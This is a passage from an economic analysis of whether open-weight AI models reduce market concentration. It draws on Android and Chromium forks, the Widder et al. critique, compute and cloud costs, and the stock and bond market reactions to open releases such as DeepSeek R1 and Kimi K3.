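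The General Court agreed with the Commission that Android's open-source licence did not constrain Google enough to offset its dominance. But the judges also found that forks could have put competitive pressure on Google if its contracts hadn't denied them a market, so the ruling does not imply that the right to fork is worthless as a check on a dominant firm.

Under the ruling, Google may still require phones that carry its apps to meet its technical standards, but it broke the law by extending its restrictions to manufacturers' other devices.

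Google now pays manufacturers for much of what it used to require of them. *Appendix C* to a later CMA decision reviews the newer contracts. Manufacturers in the UK pay Google a fee per device for its apps, while Search and Chrome are optional and free. Google pays manufacturers that display Search and Chrome prominently. The CMA examined five manufacturers, which made about three quarters of the UK's Android phones in 2024. For these five, the payments at least covered the fee, and each also received revenue-sharing payments. A manufacturer can now turn down Google's offer for a single model, which is an improvement. But a new platform would have to outbid Google, and the CMA considers the payments a barrier to entry.

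### What happened to the forks

Amazon built its Fire OS from Android's code and put it on a cheap tablet in 2011. It wanted other manufacturers to use Fire OS, but six of the largest refused, saying this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Amazon's own Fire Phone, launched in 2014, failed within about a year. Google argued in court that Fire OS had struggled for other reasons, including the lack of the Play Store. The General Court replied that those reasons weren't independent of Google's policies. Amazon's tablets survived, probably because the company sells them cheaply to people who then buy its books and videos.

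Huawei's case is an imperfect test of whether a phone maker can compete using Android's open code without Google's apps. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so its new phones lost Google's apps but could still use the open code. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Much of the fall had other causes, since the US government also cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2020 and Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor, that year. But in China, where Android phones don't come with the Play Store, losing Google's apps made little difference, and by mid-2025 Huawei was the top seller there again.

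Android's open code gave Huawei time to develop a replacement, HarmonyOS. If Android had been closed, Huawei would have had no operating system for its new phones in 2019. HarmonyOS could run Android apps when it launched on phones in 2021, and Huawei did not drop the Android code until late 2024. Forking therefore protected Huawei, but Huawei was very rich and had a huge home market beyond Google's reach.

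### Tighter control since 2025

In March 2025 Google moved all Android development to an internal copy of the code, open only to companies that license its apps. It said that merging the public and private copies wasted its engineers' time. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025) predicted little effect on most people who build forks, because they work from finished releases, but outside contributors now see code that is weeks or months old.

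Google then cut the finished releases it publishes from four a year to two, starting in 2026. heise online's *Android* (2026) notes that small forks such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS depend on these releases. Google can thus make forking harder without changing the licence.

Google's rules on who may distribute apps matter to more people. Since 30 September 2026, Google has required apps from seven stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's, to come from developers whose identity it has verified. The rule applies in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google will extend it worldwide in January 2027, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). Google says the rule is meant to stop scammers from hiding behind anonymity.

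Developers will still be able to make Android apps without registering with Google, although the campaign Keep Android Open claims that nobody will. A user can install an unregistered app by changing a setting, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026). Installing from a computer involves no wait. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing identification (Android Developers, *Android developer verification*, 2026). But few ordinary users will wait a day for an app, so a developer who wants an audience will have to register.

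Google enforces the rule through a new system service that most Android phones receive automatically. It covers Google-certified devices running any version since Android 7, released in 2016. Google could therefore change the rules on phones that other companies made and sold years ago. The rule doesn't apply to uncertified forks, but they can't include Google's apps.

### Chromium

Chromium is stronger evidence that open code makes a difference, because it includes nearly everything a browser needs. Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and Samsung's browser all use it. Microsoft replaced its own browser engine, the software that turns code into a web page, with Chromium's.

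Google still does most of the work on Chromium. It said in January 2025 that it had made about 94 percent of the contributions in 2024. Outsiders can propose changes, and some hold senior positions in the project, but most of the people who approve new web features work for Google. Google also withholds some services from other companies. In 2021 it stopped their versions of Chromium from using its service for synchronising bookmarks and passwords across devices, so they had to run their own.

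Manifest V3, a new set of rules for browser extensions such as ad blockers, tested how useful the right to fork is. Under the previous rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request a page made, such as one to load an ad, and decide whether to block it. Now the extension has to give the browser a list of blocking rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Google argued that this is faster and safer, since extensions see less of what people do online. Critics noted that Google makes most of its money from advertising. Ad blockers still work in Chrome, but the most popular one, uBlock Origin, had to offer a reduced version.

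Other Chromium browsers were free to keep the old extension system, but most followed Google. To keep code that Google has removed, developers must fit it back into every new release, which gets harder as the rest of the browser changes. The extensions also come mainly from Google's Chrome Web Store, which stopped supporting the old kind. Brave arranged to host four of the old extensions itself, but its built-in ad blocker protected it better because it doesn't depend on the extension rules.

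Google itself once made a successful fork of this kind. Chrome originally used WebKit, an engine that Apple led and had developed from the work of volunteers. In 2013 Google split off its own version. It had plenty of engineers and a browser that millions of people already used, so it could develop the engine independently, which Brave can't easily do.

A bid made during the American search case suggests how much Chrome is worth beyond its open code. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely through payments for default placement, and the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome. Perplexity, an AI search company that had already built its own browser on Chromium, offered $34.5 billion for Chrome in August 2025. It could copy almost all of the software for free, so it must have been bidding mainly for Chrome's users.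 Mehta refused to order the sale that September, partly because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini assistant, and required Google to share some search data with competitors, but he allowed Google to keep paying for placement.

### What everyone else gained

Google's open code had large benefits, though critics sometimes treat it as a trick. Phone makers got a modern operating system without paying to develop one or buying a licence. Microsoft had charged for its phone system, but in 2014 it made Windows free on small devices, as the quality ladder would predict when a free rival appears. Cheap smartphones would probably have spread more slowly without Android.

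Chromium lets a small company launch a browser without building an engine. OpenAI used it for its Atlas browser in October 2025, so Google's free code now helps one of its main competitors in AI. Android's openness barely helped the European market for phone search apps, while Chromium's let anyone with an idea for a browser try it. This is probably because websites work in any Chromium browser, but many Android apps need Google's closed services.

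### How well the comparison fits AI

| Android or Chromium | Closest counterpart in AI | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Published source code | Published weights | Close, but weights can't be patched line by line |
| Private development, public releases | Private training, public weights | Very close |
| Play Store and Play Services | An assistant's stored history, accounts and links to other apps | Loose, because a model runs without them |
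| Ban on selling forks | Limits on commercial use in some licences | Loose |
| Payments for placing Search and Chrome | Payments for placing AI assistants | Very close |

The last row describes something that is already happening. *Appendix C* records that Samsung receives financial benefits from Google for promoting Gemini on its phones. An open model with equally good answers would have to overcome the same habit that kept people on Google Search.

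An equivalent of the Play Store is harder to find for open-weight models. An Android fork can run without Google, but most of a phone's value to its owner comes from apps that somebody else wrote. Nearly all of a model's value is in the file itself, so a hospital that downloads Kimi K3 doesn't need an account with Moonshot or a store full of compatible apps, and the model works just as well if nobody else uses it.

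Free models could become poorer substitutes for a company's assistant as people use AI less for answers and more for getting things done. Suppose an assistant has two years of someone's conversations and permission to use their email, calendar and bank. The user would have to rebuild all of that before a free model of the same quality worked as well. The company that held the history and permissions could publish its weights and lose very little, much as Google publishes Android's code.

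On a phone, Android itself may play this role, since an assistant needs Google's cooperation to wake up when someone speaks or to act inside other apps. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission required Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission adopted final decision requiring Google to implement measures*). An open model can benefit from that decision, but publishing its weights would not have secured the same access.

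The comparison also fails because Android had no close substitute. Google had more than 95 percent of the market outside China for phone systems that manufacturers could license, so a manufacturer that disliked its terms had no comparable system to switch to. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta and Nvidia all publish models, and many applications can switch between them with little work. If Alibaba barred its users from using DeepSeek's models, most of them could switch to another developer's models.

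A closed vendor with the best model would be better placed to copy Google's contracts. It could offer large customers a discount for running no open models anywhere in the company. A customer that needed the vendor for its hardest 10 percent of tasks might then give up open models for the other 90 percent, just as manufacturers gave up Android forks to keep the Play Store. OpenAI has offered discounts to customers that commit to more of its products, but there is no public report of a vendor forbidding open models.

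## Does open release leave compute, data, labour and distribution in the same hands?

Google could give away Android's code and keep its hold on Android phones because phone makers still needed the Play Store. Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that AI companies can similarly publish a model while a few firms keep the computing power, data and workers needed to build one and sell it widely. They published a later version in *Nature* in 2024, and their argument is probably the best-known case against expecting much from open weights.

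### The argument, resource by resource

Widder and colleagues went through what a company needs to build and run a large AI system and asked how much of it anyone can share. In outline, they argue:

1. A large AI system requires development software, computing power, data and human labour as well as a trained model.
2. The development software is mostly free, but Meta and Google built the two main packages and steer them towards their own products.
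3. Computing power is scarce and expensive, both for training a model and for running it for the public, and a handful of companies control it.
4. Anyone can download huge collections of web text, but turning them into good training data takes money and skill, and the leading developers keep their own data secret.
5. Labelling data and correcting a model's answers takes so many people that the bill is large even at very low wages.
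6. A published model lets others start from the finished product, but they inherit its developer's decisions and still have to pay to run it.
7. So openness alone doesn't let outsiders build a frontier model or sell one at scale, and it can't bring about meaningful competition.

The paper accepts that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, which makes some kinds of auditing possible. Its example is GPT-Neo, for which the non-profit EleutherAI published the weights, training details and data. The paper describes this kind of openness as necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient.

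They also claim, more controversially, that large companies use open releases to strengthen their position. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, hobbyists began improving it for free. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta was the one clear winner, because it could put the hobbyists' improvements straight into its products.

### Who has the computing power?

Akimitsu's figures from July 2026 support the claim about computing power much better for chips than for cloud companies.

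| Layer | Largest share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models, 2025 | Not given | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
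| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Three companies have 63 percent of the cloud market, but its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is below 1,800, the level above which US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated. Both figures cover every kind of cloud computing, including ordinary websites and company databases. Presumably far fewer companies could rent out tens of thousands of linked AI chips.

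The low scores for models should also be read with caution. The 490 is based on the number of models each organisation released, so a model nobody uses counts as much as Claude. The 1,150 is based on usage on OpenRouter. On Vercel's gateway in the same month, the index for spending was at least 4,400, higher than the score for high-bandwidth memory. Measured by spending, the model layer may therefore be one of the more concentrated ones, and the steady rise in concentration that Akimitsu reports from models to chips disappears.

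In 2023 Widder and colleagues wrote that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology companies could build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. That is less true now, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were both new companies. But the frontier has become more concentrated by country. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

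### Anthropic's landlords

The term "Big Tech" can hide the difference between owning computing power and owning a frontier model. Anthropic has one of the best models in the world, but it rents much of its computing power from other companies, some of which compete with it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its share-sale filing of 10 November. About half is due before the end of 2030. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

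Much of the money spent on compute goes to a few firms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes three cloud companies minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, and Google sells a rival model. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

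Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic warned investors that it might have to lower its prices. If open models forced it to charge 10 percent less and its sales volume did not rise, it would lose about $6.8 billion in revenue a year at its third-quarter rate of sales, and its obligations to Google and Amazon would stay the same.

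Open weights could therefore shift power from a frontier lab to its suppliers. The shift has limits, because Anthropic's suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Google, for example, would struggle to replace a customer that has promised it $121 billion.

Anthropic's accounts also weaken part of the critique. Widder and colleagues cited estimates that running a popular model can cost far more than training it, in which case free weights would save very little. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A company that downloads a finished model avoids the research and development expense. That greatly benefits anyone who wants to use or resell a model of today's quality, but it doesn't help a company that wants to build the next one.

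### Moonshot's shortage

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later. The company said that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to its capacity, and that it would reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips (Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many people complained that K3 was slow. According to Taboga's figures, K3 produced text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5.

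Taboga takes the pause as direct evidence that a frontier model is not a complete product without the capacity to serve it. That is right, but it is an odd argument against open weights, because Moonshot didn't publish K3's weights until 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). At the time of the pause, K3 was in effect a closed model with one supplier. After the release, an American host that accepted Moonshot's licence could run K3 on chips that export controls keep out of China. Publishing the weights was therefore a partial remedy for the shortage, although Moonshot earns less when customers go to another host.

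Anthropic also needed extra capacity quickly that summer, and could afford it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The $5 billion was about seventeen times Moonshot's reported annual revenue in June.

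A newcomer has to secure computing capacity early as well as raise the money for it. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. A new company that wants a large cluster at short notice will find that others have already reserved much of what exists.

### Data

In 2023, open models seemed to have less training text than closed ones. Widder and colleagues noted that the largest open models were trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while Google's PaLM 2 had reportedly used 3.6 trillion. Two years later, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. A well-funded newcomer can evidently get enough text, but cleaning and combining it still takes a lot of work. The team behind BLOOM, an early open model, combined 498 data sets and filtered them partly by hand.

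Records of how people use a model are much harder to get. If a programmer rejects a model's suggestion and writes a better one, the two versions together make a useful training example, and the company that serves the model may be able to keep it. Taboga points out that such records are hard to buy or replicate because they are a by-product of having customers. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, Anthropic has its business customers, and xAI has developers' work from Cursor. Google and Meta also have decades of material from YouTube, search and social networks.

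An open release spreads usage data more widely than a closed model would, but it leaves the developer with less to train on. When a law firm runs Moonshot's K3 through an American host, for example, the lawyers' corrections stay with the firm or the host, and Moonshot does not receive them. Meanwhile, the four largest American labs' closed models processed nearly forty times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025. Those labs have therefore probably gained usage data, except where customers forbid them to train on it.

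These records would be much less valuable if a rival could extract what a model has learned by querying it, a practice called distillation. Taboga considers it an open question whether rivals can do this, and the disputed accusations of distillation against Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't settled it.

Companies can also pay for labelled data, but not all sellers are independent of the large AI firms. Widder and colleagues named Amazon Mechanical Turk, Sama and Scale AI as the best-known labelling platforms. Amazon owns Mechanical Turk, and Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025. A new developer may therefore have to buy data from a competitor or from a company that a competitor partly owns.

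### Labour

AI developers depend on data workers to label examples, compare a model's answers and screen out violent or abusive material. OpenAI hired some in Kenya through Sama, for less than $2 an hour according to reporting that Widder and colleagues cite. The workers had to read disturbing text repeatedly with little support, and they later formed a union and petitioned Kenya's parliament. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them benefits from this work for free, but the workers receive nothing more.

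Data labour is probably a smaller barrier to new companies than it was in 2023. When DeepSeek trained R1 to reason, a program rather than a person checked many of the answers. That method works less well for tasks such as comforting a patient or drafting a tactful letter, where a person has to judge the result. Developers publish little about their data workers, so the current cost of this labour is hard to estimate.

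Experienced researchers are scarce and expensive, as Meta's pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars showed. But a company can't own researchers the way it owns chips. Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI. Published research spreads some of the same expertise, as it did from DeepSeek to Moonshot. Weights alone are less helpful, because people who download a model can't learn from them how its developer trained it or which experiments failed.

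Of the resources in the critique, skilled labour seems to be the one the largest companies control least. They can outbid everyone else for a researcher, but they can't stop that person from leaving and taking their knowledge with them.

### Distribution

Widder and colleagues' list of resources leaves out access to users, which may protect incumbents best. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, of which the model is only one part. For example, a model's weights don't contain this morning's share price, because its training ended earlier. To find the price quickly, an assistant needs an up-to-date index of the web and machines that can search it. Similarly, a coding service needs software that can read a company's files, run tests and recover when something fails.

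American labs increasingly sell all this as a package. They also have very large numbers of users, whose past conversations and connections to other software don't move easily to a competitor. A free model that replaces only the weights is a partial substitute for that package, even if it scores higher on every test.

Banks, hospitals and government offices need a supplier to accept liability, and may also require it to document how it handles their data, keep the data in a particular country and submit to audits. Chinese developers face an additional difficulty because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence. An American host can run a Chinese model without sending customers' prompts to China, but the buyer would still have to check the weights for problems.

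Taboga thinks only a small, though important, group of customers can turn published weights into a working service. But most customers don't need to, because dozens of inference providers will do it for them. The same four labs' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell sharply in the first half of 2026, so their packages didn't keep customers who could switch easily. Those customers are mostly software developers, however. Distribution probably protects incumbents best among people who never choose a model, such as an office worker who uses whatever assistant came with the company's email.

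### Why owning the right assets can matter more than the invention

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out to companies that copy them. An invention usually needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff or a repair service, before it can make money. If the invention is easy to copy and these assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets.

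His best-known example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI began selling the first one in the early 1970s, and its inventor won a Nobel Prize. But the machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, and General Electric already had a large business supplying hospitals. EMI lost its lead within about six years and soon left the market.

Publishing a model's weights deliberately makes the model easy to copy. Suppose a hospital would pay up to 100 for a system that summarises patient records, and running it costs 30, leaving a surplus of 70. While the model is closed, its developer can take much of that surplus. Once the weights are public, if ten companies can host the model with the guarantees the hospital needs, competition pushes the price down to about 30 and the hospital gets nearly all of the surplus. If only one company can, it can charge nearly 100 and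 keep nearly all of the surplus.

The theory therefore predicts that incumbents gain from a free model only where they own something that others can't easily rent or build. Ordinary hosting doesn't seem to qualify, since many companies offer it. A cluster large enough for frontier training might, and so might a billion users' conversation histories. Finding out whether cloud companies and chipmakers have collected most of the gains would require looking at their prices and profits.

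Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Frank Nagle applied the theory to AI in "Old Moats for New Models" (2024). They expected control over complementary assets to produce a concentrated market, as it had in earlier technologies. They suggested that the best hope for open AI might be a large company that broke with the others and used openness to compete against them. Meta looked like that company in 2024, before it began keeping its best models closed.

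The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 offers some support. Over the three days around the launch, shares in the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell 35 and 17 percent respectively. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models, fell about 1 percent, and Xiaomi rose almost 4 percent. Taboga attributes the difference to the larger companies' customers, infrastructure and distribution. But models are a small part of what Alibaba and Tencent sell, so their share prices would hardly have moved even if K3 had ruined their AI laboratories. Earnings reports and a wider fall in chip stocks over the same days make the comparison even less reliable.

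### What openness can still do

Defenders of open weights often argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to build and run, so concentrated computing power will matter less. In 2023 a Stanford team took down Alpaca, a chatbot built on a model small enough for a laptop, partly because it cost too much to run for the public. By 2026, AT&T was using customised open models for much of its customer-service work. Greater efficiency has widened the range of organisations that can use AI.

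Greater efficiency does not necessarily let developers with less compute catch up. If everyone matched the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3 over K2, which came out a year earlier, a university with a fixed set of chips could do 2.5 times as much as before. Akimitsu cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. A leading lab that kept to that pace and made the same efficiency gain could do ten times as much as before, so its advantage over the university would quadruple. The university would still be better off, especially if its work didn't require the best model.

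Public computing would address the shortage more directly. In *AI and the Commons* (2024), the European think tank Open Future accepts Widder and colleagues' diagnosis but argues that openness is still worth preserving. It wants the EU to fund trustworthy shared data sets and computing power for open-source researchers. Open Future calls its view the "paradox of open" because openness can both challenge concentrated power and help create it.

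Public projects have trained models on public supercomputers, but only on a small scale. Researchers trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, although they then ran the finished model on Amazon's cloud. At $2 per chip-hour, training the Swiss model Apertus on public machines would cost roughly $12 million. Anthropic spent about 800 times as much on computing and infrastructure for research and development in six months. That figure includes experiments and several models, so the comparison overstates the gap, but a government that wanted a public competitor at the frontier would still need to spend billions. It could support a great deal of useful research and many adapted models for much less.

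The simplest reply is that open weights can help without solving the whole problem. A company that halves its AI bill by using an open model is better off even if Nvidia still makes the chips. And if openness is necessary for a competitive AI industry, as Widder and colleagues say, losing it would leave the industry further from being competitive. Their argument shows that open weights are not enough, but it doesn't show that they achieve nothing.

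The objection would be stronger if openness got in the way of better remedies. Widder and colleagues wrote their paper partly because some of the loudest demands to exempt open models from regulation came from the companies those models were supposed to threaten. If lawmakers believe that published weights have solved concentration, they may see less reason to examine cloud contracts or pay for public computing. But the EU's exemption for open models doesn't cover models whose licences restrict use by large companies, so lawmakers can evidently reward openness without accepting a company's own definition of it.

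## Do cloud providers and chipmakers capture the gains from open models?

Chipmakers and cloud companies have made enormous profits since good open models appeared, but open models probably caused only a small part of them. Economic theory does predict that some money will move to these companies, because competition among hosts pushes an open model's price towards the cost of running it, and most of that cost goes to the owners of chips and data centres. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that once weights are free, running models becomes the main continuing cost of AI and having trained a large one no longer protects a company from competitors.

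### Where a dollar of hosted inference goes

Suppose a company pays the inference provider Fireworks a dollar to run an open model. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50 percent, so around 50 cents goes to running the model. As a hypothetical, assume that all of this is rent for chips and that the cloud company that owns them keeps 30 percent of it, or about 15 cents, as its margin.

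The remaining 35 cents covers the cost of owning and running the chips. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, calculates the hourly cost of a chip as

Pk / 8,760T + (W / 1,000) × PUE × c + o.

The first term spreads the chip's price, P, over a working life of T = 4 years, with k = 1.5 to allow for the rest of the system. The second term, for electricity, multiplies the chip's power in watts, W, by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overheads (PUE), and by a price, c, of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The last term, o, is $0.25 an hour for operations. For Nvidia's GB300 chip, Matsuoka's figures imply about $2.36 an hour for hardware (86 percent of the total), $0.25 for operations (9 percent) and $0.15 for electricity (5 percent).

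The chip accounts for two thirds of the hardware cost. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter ending in October 2026, so it keeps about three quarters of what the cloud company pays for the chip.

| Who gets the dollar | Cents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider, before salaries and research | 50 | Sacra's estimate for Fireworks |
| Cloud company's margin | 15 | Hypothetical |
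| Nvidia's gross profit | 15 | Nvidia's average gross margin |
| Nvidia's suppliers, including memory makers | 5 | The rest of the chip's price |
| Makers of the rest of the system | 10 | Matsuoka's multiplier |
| Data-centre operations | 3 | Matsuoka |
| Electricity | 2 | Matsuoka |
| Developer of the open model | 0 | Permissive licence |

Nvidia also sells networking equipment, so its real share is probably larger. The split depends on the hardware too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a baseline chip price of $0.79 an hour, less than a third of the $2.76 that Matsuoka's figures imply for a GB300. At that price, electricity would account for a larger share unless the cheaper chip used much less of it.

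The inference provider keeps more than one would expect if competition had pushed the price down to cost. Hosts do compete, and Demirer and colleagues found that 14 open models each had at least ten hosts in late 2025. Weighted by use, the price of an open model changed in 10.5 percent of weeks, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. But customers have reasons to pay more than the lowest price, because some hosts generated text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and Fireworks also helps customers adapt models.

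### When competition helps the owners of chips

If competition forces Fireworks to cut its price from a dollar to 60 cents and its costs don't change, Nvidia still gets 15 cents, though its share of the price rises from 15 to 25 percent. The customer saves the 40 cents that Fireworks used to keep. Chipmakers and cloud companies gain from cheaper tokens only if customers use more chips or a shortage lets the chips' owners charge more to rent them out.

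For example, suppose there are 100 chips, each costs its owner $2 an hour, and hosts want to rent 200 − 25r of them at a rent of r dollars an hour. Hosts would want 150 chips at $2, so the rent rises to $4, where they want 100. If a popular open model then raises demand by 50 chips at every price, the rent rises to $6, and the owners collect the whole increase. If anyone could add chips at $2 an hour, the rent would stay at $2 and the owners would make no extra profit.

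Chips seemed scarce in 2026. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that hosts were finding it harder to get enough capacity. In *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, Galaxy, a financial company with its own data-centre business, links recent open releases to higher rents for Nvidia's H100 chips and heavier use of them. But it shows only that the increases followed the releases, and closed labs were also renting all the chips they could find at the time.

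A shortage is most profitable for companies that bought chips before prices rose. Matsuoka measures a chip's cost per petabyte of data moved through its memory, and the speed of that movement limits how fast the chip can generate text. A new GB300 costs $0.174 per petabyte, including its purchase price, while an H100 that is already paid for costs $0.054 to keep running. At a market price of $0.174 per petabyte, the GB300's owner breaks even and the H100's owner takes in $0.12 above running costs.

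Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow from 3.2 times in 2026 to about 1.9 times in 2027, then widen again once companies have paid off newer chips. On this view, the advantage passes from one established owner to another and never reaches newcomers. But the comparison makes established owners look richer than they are, because they paid for the H100s too, and part of the 12 cents is the return on that investment.

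### Two releases and two falls in share prices

Chip shares fell after both of the important releases that Taboga compared, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The shares might have been expected to rise if investors thought chipmakers would capture the gains from open models.

R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60. K3 launched at $3 and $15, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 used a lot of tokens, so it saved only 29 percent on a standard set of tests, which cost $2,437 to run on K3 and $3,443 on Sol. The same tests cost $712 on Z.ai's open GLM-5.2.

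| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Event window | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| Other news in the window | Company earnings | Company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks, re-escalation of the US–Iran war |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
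| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. If a company could train and run a good model for so little, the world might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. K3 came with no similar claim of low cost. It added another competing model at an existing price, so the heaviest losses fell on Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models.

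Taboga warns that the returns are not estimates of what the releases caused. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so they aren't upper limits on the effect either. The returns also depend on the windows, which Taboga chose by following market commentary. The R1 window starts four days after the model's release and runs from Friday's close to Monday's, so it covers only the trading day on which Nvidia's shares crashed. The K3 window covers two trading days.

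Comparing each share with the wider market removes some of the effect of other news. In January 2025, Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100, which is hard to explain without R1. During the K3 episode in July 2026, it fell only 1.5 points more than the Nasdaq 100, and less than the semiconductor index, so we can infer very little from that episode about how investors expected open models to affect Nvidia in particular. Amazon and Meta, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly after R1. Investors may have expected cheaper AI to benefit buyers of computing at the expense of sellers, but two small movements are weak evidence.

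### Bond prices around 47 releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, a larger sample than two dramatic weeks. He measured how US government bond yields moved, compared with their usual trend, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields partly reflect what investors expect about economic growth and borrowing.

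Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. In the main tests, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, though the rise around open releases is less certain by itself. Björkegren also shuffled the release dates 5,000 times and rarely got a gap as large. Neither the models' performance nor their country of origin explained the pattern.

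But the windows overlap heavily. Forty-seven windows of 31 days add up to 1,457 days, and the period has only about 700 trading days, so a typical day falls in two windows. Björkegren's method separates the effects of the releases by assuming that they add up. It also assumes that companies don't time open and closed releases differently relative to other economic news.

Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more kinds of companies to borrow to invest in AI, for example by building their own computing clusters, which would benefit chip sellers. But he lists several other explanations for the change in bond yields, including different expectations about growth or catastrophe, and bond yields can't show which companies will profit. Share prices might, but his share-price data are too noisy. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open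 releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases.

### What the companies earned

So far, the investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 have been wrong about demand for chips. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, twice as much as a year earlier, of which $77.5 billion was operating profit.

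Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies came to $60.1 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The reported growth rates imply that these sales rose by about 70 percent in a year. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion over the same period. This faster-growing group includes companies that run open models, but also clouds such as CoreWeave that rent chips to closed labs.

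Cloud companies are also selling far more AI. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all its previous history. Matsuoka puts the large cloud companies' operating margins on open-weight tokens above 33 percent. That figure is hard to check, because Lambert has never seen these companies separate their open-model business from the rest.

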